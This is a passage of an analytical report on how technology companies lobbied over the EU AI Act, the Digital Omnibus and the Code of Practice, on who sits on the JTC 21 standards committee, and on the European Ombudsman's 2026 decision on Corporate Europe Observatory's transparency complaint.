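**Sensitive data.** Under narrow conditions, the Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health data, to detect and correct bias. The Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems. Google and the Information Technology Industry Council had both asked for such an extension, though Google had earlier asked that providers not be required to test for discrimination.

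The comparisons on data protection vary more in quality. Google asked the German government to let companies refuse people access to their own data if answering took "disproportionate effort". The Commission proposed letting companies refuse if a person abuses the right of access for purposes unrelated to data protection. Both would weaken that right, but on different grounds, so the match is much looser than the groups imply. On automated decisions, the groups conclude that insurers' lobbying was probably decisive and that Big Tech merely benefits. They deserve credit for not attributing every change to the same companies.

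The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* includes company responses to the analysis. In their earlier submissions, DIGITALEUROPE said companies needed time to adapt to standards, and Google argued that wider use of sensitive data would help developers build fairer systems. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl answer that statistical corrections for bias often fail, in which case companies would hold more sensitive data for little benefit.

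The analysis also covers lobbying of Parliament. Meta had met far-right members 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the whole previous term, though Parliament's 2023 disclosure reform probably accounts for some of that increase. The text comparison stops at the Commission's proposal, which Parliament and the Council could still amend, so even wording that matches exactly is not yet law.

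### Other explanations for the matches

A rule may change in the way a company requested because the company lobbied for it, because someone else wanted the same change, or because the drafters decided on it independently. The three AI Act proposals differ a good deal in how strongly they suggest lobbying influence. Some delay was likely even without lobbying, because the standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. DOT Europe's request on the registration duty is better evidence of influence, because the duty is in an obscure paragraph that few people outside the industry had any reason to attack, though a Commission looking for paperwork to cut could have found it unaided.

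At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of making Europe a leading AI continent, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code of Practice would create no "extra burden". Virkkunen said this a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, so it is difficult to separate the companies' influence from the Commission's own aims. The Digital Omnibus, however, belongs to a deregulation programme that also covers social and environmental law, and technology companies are unlikely to be responsible for all of it. Their lobbying more plausibly affected which digital rules the Commission chose to cut than its decision to cut rules at all.

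The US government was pushing in the same direction. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that regulation could "kill" AI, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs over European taxes and fines on US technology companies. It also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, which Euronews and others reported in late April. The third draft came out in March, so the letter probably doesn't explain the changes in it, though the earlier threats might. The groups regard this pressure as another form of lobbying and say Big Tech "weaponised" the US government. They may be right, but they cite no document in which a company asks for the letter or the tariffs.

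A simpler explanation for the companies' influence on the Code than secret access or pressure from Washington is that the Commission needed the big providers' signatures. A civil society representative told the groups that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". If that is right, the companies would have had much the same influence without closed workshops, and publishing the minutes would have revealed the bargaining without changing who held the stronger position.

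The groups pay little attention to the industry requests that failed, which are also evidence of how much influence the companies had. Industry opposed external evaluation, but the final Code requires independent evaluators to test the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the provider searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. The companies had avoided such a duty in the Act itself. Several copyright duties became stricter after the US letter, when the pressure was presumably greatest, and Meta refused to sign the final Code. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission stopped short of the general pause Meta wanted and of ending all registration.

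Neither investigation counts how many of the industry's requests succeeded or compares the industry's success rate with civil society's. Since the groups chose which passages to print, a reader can't tell whether the matches are typical. The discrimination case comes closest to a fair comparison, because CDT asked for a wider definition, Google and Microsoft asked for a weaker status, and the chairs moved towards the companies. After civil society protested, the final text moved partly back. Timing alone is no better evidence that Google caused the first change than that the protesters caused the second.

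## Who writes the AI standards, and what the European Ombudsman decided

The Commission published the drafts of the Code of Practice, so anyone could compare them. JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards for high-risk AI, shares its working documents only with participants and does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore had to reconstruct the membership for *Bias baked in*, mostly from LinkedIn.

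### A membership list from LinkedIn

The group searched for variants of "JTC21" and counted people who claimed to take part, or whom other people's posts clearly described as taking part. It found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages, bringing the total to 143.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
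| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory emphasises the combined 55% share of companies and consultancies. It could not confirm every person's membership, though several sources thought the list looked accurate. Consultants have an obvious reason to advertise a seat on the committee that writes the EU's AI standards, because it helps them sell their expertise, while a civil servant gains little by mentioning it. But Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect that some kinds of members advertise themselves more than others.

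The list is also incomplete. JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, according to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). If there were exactly 200, the list would be missing 57 of them. The business share would then be 39% if none of those 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and 67.5% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the sample alone can't establish a business majority.

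Corporate Europe Observatory's count gives even less support to the report's subtitle, "How Big Tech sets its own AI standards". The group found four current Microsoft employees, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, which makes at least seven of 143 people, or about 5%. It names nobody from Apple or Meta. IBM and Huawei had four each. More than half of the company representatives were European, although most European companies had only one. If Big Tech does dominate JTC 21, it must be because its employees do more of the work or have allies who speak for them.

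JTC 21 has since collected its own figures through a questionnaire sent out in March 2025 by its task group on inclusiveness, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no percentages or response rate, and the results are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that outsiders can't open. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer.

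In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It's unclear what the Commission based this on, since it later said it had no access to the experts' affiliations, apart from the national body that appointed each one.

The two counts may not conflict. If the 24 consultants called themselves independent and the 29 others are mostly officials, 89 of the 143 people Corporate Europe Observatory counted (62%) would fall into the questionnaire's non-industry categories, and only the 38% from companies would count as industry. Whether business has a majority could therefore depend on how one classifies consultants, and to classify them sensibly one would need to know who pays them.

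### How one company can have several voices

Experts in JTC 21's working groups draft the standards by consensus, but national standards bodies vote on them. A company can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, for a fee that is small for a multinational. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that experts from the same company defended each other's comments while representing different countries. An anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and all turned out to have "the same line manager". In these meetings, participants hear only a speaker's name and country, so they can easily mistake one company's position for agreement among several countries.

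Consultants make corporate influence harder to detect. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee, who don't have to disclose which clients they represent. Insiders also suggested that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office. Corporate Europe Observatory does not identify any company that did this, so it remains an allegation, but under the current rules other participants probably wouldn't notice if it happened.

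The evidence on national committees is firmer because a few national bodies publish their membership lists. Industry makes up more than half of the French AI committee, and civil society 4%. On the British committee, which still takes part in European standardisation, two of 89 members come from civil society. On the Dutch committee, 30 of 52 members are from industry. These lists are a better basis for the complaint than the LinkedIn count because the national bodies have votes and the Annex III organisations do not.

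Microsoft employees also regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee agreed, so they can't simply vote as Microsoft would like, but they can choose how forcefully to argue and when to raise a question. Microsoft and the Irish standards body hosted a JTC 21 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission replied that national bodies take turns as hosts and choose the venue, and that the next plenary was at a university in Bath.

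An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five do any drafting. If that is typical, membership numbers are a poor guide to influence, and civil society may have more influence than its 9% share of members suggests. Small Business Standards, the Annex III organisation for small firms, chairs the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group.

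Limited funding restricts what the four Annex III organisations can do. The EU gives them about €4.2 million a year in total for their work on all standards, including AI. Experts usually pay their own travel costs. Someone from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

CEN and CENELEC have agreements with the global standards bodies ISO and IEC to give priority to international standards that meet European needs. One candidate for JTC 21 to adopt was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI. According to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committee, US technology companies pushed hard to make it the quality management standard for the AI Act. The Microsoft employee who had edited it at the international level was also JTC 21's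 editor for the subject.

The standard did not fit the Act in two respects. It covers an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products. It also addresses risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

The second difference would affect, for example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Under the ISO definition, the company could balance the risk of discriminatory rankings against the profit it would lose by fixing the software. Under the Act, it has to reduce the risk to applicants to an acceptable level, and its lost profit does not count as a relevant risk.

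JTC 21 eventually went through the text line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from the rest. The European Commission also ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17, the Act's provision on quality management. The best-documented attempt by large companies to supply an AI standard therefore failed in its main aim.

The dispute delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that Big Tech wanted the delay, but they had no proof. The lack of finished standards later gave the industry a good argument for postponing the high-risk rules.

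Other international texts may have met less resistance. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were highly similar to ISO/IEC ones, according to a progress chart that the committee's chair published in autumn 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of these international standards, and six of those editors represented companies.

### The complaint and the Commission's reply

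Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK). Its four requests concern experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, working documents and the balance of interests.

Its legal argument rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and check their final drafts against the law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies' funding* (Fortuna, Euronews, 2024) reported that the second judgment threatened a lucrative business, because many standards bodies sell their standards.

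In January 2025 the European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. In the letter opening the inquiry, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found this hard to reconcile with the case law. By February 2026 the Commission recognised its "central role" before, during and after the drafting. This is a useful result of the inquiry, though the change is partly one of emphasis, since the Commission had already mentioned its power to reject finished standards in January 2025.

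The Commission conceded much less on secrecy. It argued that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, and that drafts, agendas and minutes are therefore not part of EU law or covered by the 2024 judgment. It also said it would have to refuse a request for such documents because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

The first argument is a fair reading of the judgment but doesn't settle the question. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. A bill isn't law either until a parliament passes it, and parliaments publish bills because people need to see them while they can still be changed. The public enquiry partly serves this purpose, but commenters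 don't learn who proposed a clause or which alternatives the committee rejected.

Corporate Europe Observatory made the secrecy rules look stricter than they are. It quoted CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct as committing participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full rule, quoted in the Commission's reply, applies only when participants use information that is not in the official minutes, and even then they may name people who consent.

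The rules on documents are stricter and bar the cooperating bodies from sharing working papers with anyone else. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), which is part of the effort to open up the process, refers readers to their national standards body for details because the projects are confidential.

### Could the Commission require disclosure without excluding companies?

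The Commission's main objection to the expert-group rules is that their conflict-of-interest declaration would shut out AI companies. It says JTC 21 needs people from industry, who know how AI systems are built and whose employers will be the main users of the standards.

This is a good argument against that particular rule, but it doesn't justify keeping an expert's employer secret, and none of Corporate Europe Observatory's four requests would require companies to leave. The Commission itself treats disclosure as a separate issue, saying only that someone "would have to" assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, which suggests that nobody had.

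The French and British standards bodies publish who sits on their AI committees. Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Huawei sit on both committees, so publication evidently hasn't driven them away.

In January 2025 the Commission cited data protection and copyright as reasons for not publishing JTC 21's minutes and list of participants. A table showing how many experts each organisation sends would contain no names or copied text, though outsiders could probably guess who an organisation's only expert was. CEN and CENELEC would first have to collect information on each expert's organisation, since their platform lists only the national body that appointed the expert.

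Naming consultants' clients would be harder because consultancies usually promise confidentiality, although they already have to name clients in the Transparency Register.

The commercial objection is strongest for working documents, because drafts eventually become standards that national bodies sell. CEN and CENELEC could address much of it by publishing minutes without the draft text. The Commission already has to publish its expert groups' minutes, as it told the European Ombudsman in an earlier inquiry.

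The request for better balance is the only one that might reduce companies' role. The Commission could pay for more civil society experts without removing anyone, but that would not stop one company from having people in seven delegations. To address that, JTC 21 would need to limit the number of experts per company, or at least require experts who work for the same company to say so when they speak. The second option would take little effort and would directly address the false consensus that insiders described.

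The Commission stresses that CEN and CENELEC's rules of procedure are internal matters, but it has some leverage. Its request for AI standards already requires the two bodies to report every six months on how they have ensured appropriate representation, so a future request could ask for figures on affiliation. The EU also helps fund them.

### The decision of 25 November 2026

In the April letter, Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts on inclusiveness. The remaining questions were about transparency. Anjinho asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal instruments to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about the drafting.

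The decision came five months later. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration for three reasons:

- The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable throughout the process.
- It subjects the resulting standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them.
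- It is working to increase civil society's participation.

Anjinho nonetheless stressed that procedures for designing such important measures should be transparent. In the decision, she encourages the Commission to use "the means at its disposal" to encourage standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and adds suggestions for doing so, which the official summary does not list. This is a mild request, since the Commission only has to encourage others, and a suggestion is weaker than the formal recommendation that can follow a finding of maladministration. The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later used a firmer verb, "to ensure", to describe what Anjinho had asked the Commission to do regarding the standards bodies.

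Corporate Europe Observatory lost on its main accusation, that the Commission was neglecting its duties, but won some support for more openness. These outcomes are compatible because the Ombudsman can judge only EU institutions, and the Commission may have supervised CEN and CENELEC properly while their committee, JTC 21, remained closed to the public. The summary of the decision contains no finding on whether large technology companies dominate the committee, although Anjinho had asked to inspect a list of members with their affiliations.

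The second reason is the most important, because a thorough review could catch a bad standard whoever wrote it. There is some evidence that the European Commission's review works. In February 2025, about a dozen officials examined all the drafts and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is stronger evidence. The Commission also decided to review the AI standards itself, whereas it had used Ernst & Young, which has people on JTC 21, to assess earlier standards.

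But the review has limits. The officials work from a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which includes clear wording, reproducible tests and consistency with EU law. A standard that precisely defines how much bias a recruitment system may have could meet all of these criteria and still allow too much. The Commission says it will also assess the level of protection, but it believes it cannot interfere with technical content if a standard meets the law's requirements. The acceptable amount of bias is both a technical detail and the main political question where fundamental rights are concerned, so it is hard to predict how far the officials would challenge it.

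### Common specifications and the state of the standards

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can issue its own technical rules, called "common specifications", instead of relying on private standards, for example when the harmonised standards are deficient. A public authority would then decide how much risk is acceptable, which would answer Vranken's objection to delegating public policy to a private body. The Commission could also apply its expert-group rules to any outsiders who advised it.

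If the Commission wrote common specifications, it would still need advice from the same engineers, because only a handful of its officials follow JTC 21. Lobbyists would presumably turn to the Commission, whose recorded meetings on AI were already mostly with business. Common specifications would make it clearer who is responsible, and probably who took part, but would not guarantee that civil society gets a better hearing.

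In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power. It wanted to support JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance to fill the gaps, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. It was also "concerned" about delays to the standards, which it had originally wanted in 2025.

Some of the work had apparently reached public consultation by June 2026. Røise (2026) reported in *Roper varsko om viktig høring*, on the Norwegian news site Digi.no, that Standards Norway was urging Norwegian organisations to comment in a consultation on AI that month, but the technology sector had been quiet. An open consultation evidently doesn't guarantee wide participation, even by companies. The Council gave its final approval to the simplified AI rules the same month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

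In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation law with clearer deadlines, which should cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four. The proposal would also clarify when the Commission can use common specifications as a back-up and let other standards organisations contribute, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Smaller firms should find it easier to take part. Letting in more organisations could disadvantage civil society if it has no seat in them, as Dornier said is often the case at ISO and IEC.

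*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for the industry group OpenForum Europe, explains that the new law would repeal the 2012 regulation. That regulation is the legal basis for the Annex III organisations' participation, so they have a lot at stake in the negotiations. Parliament and the Council could also use the new law to require standards bodies to publish their experts' affiliations, so that the Commission would no longer have to rely on encouraging them to do so.
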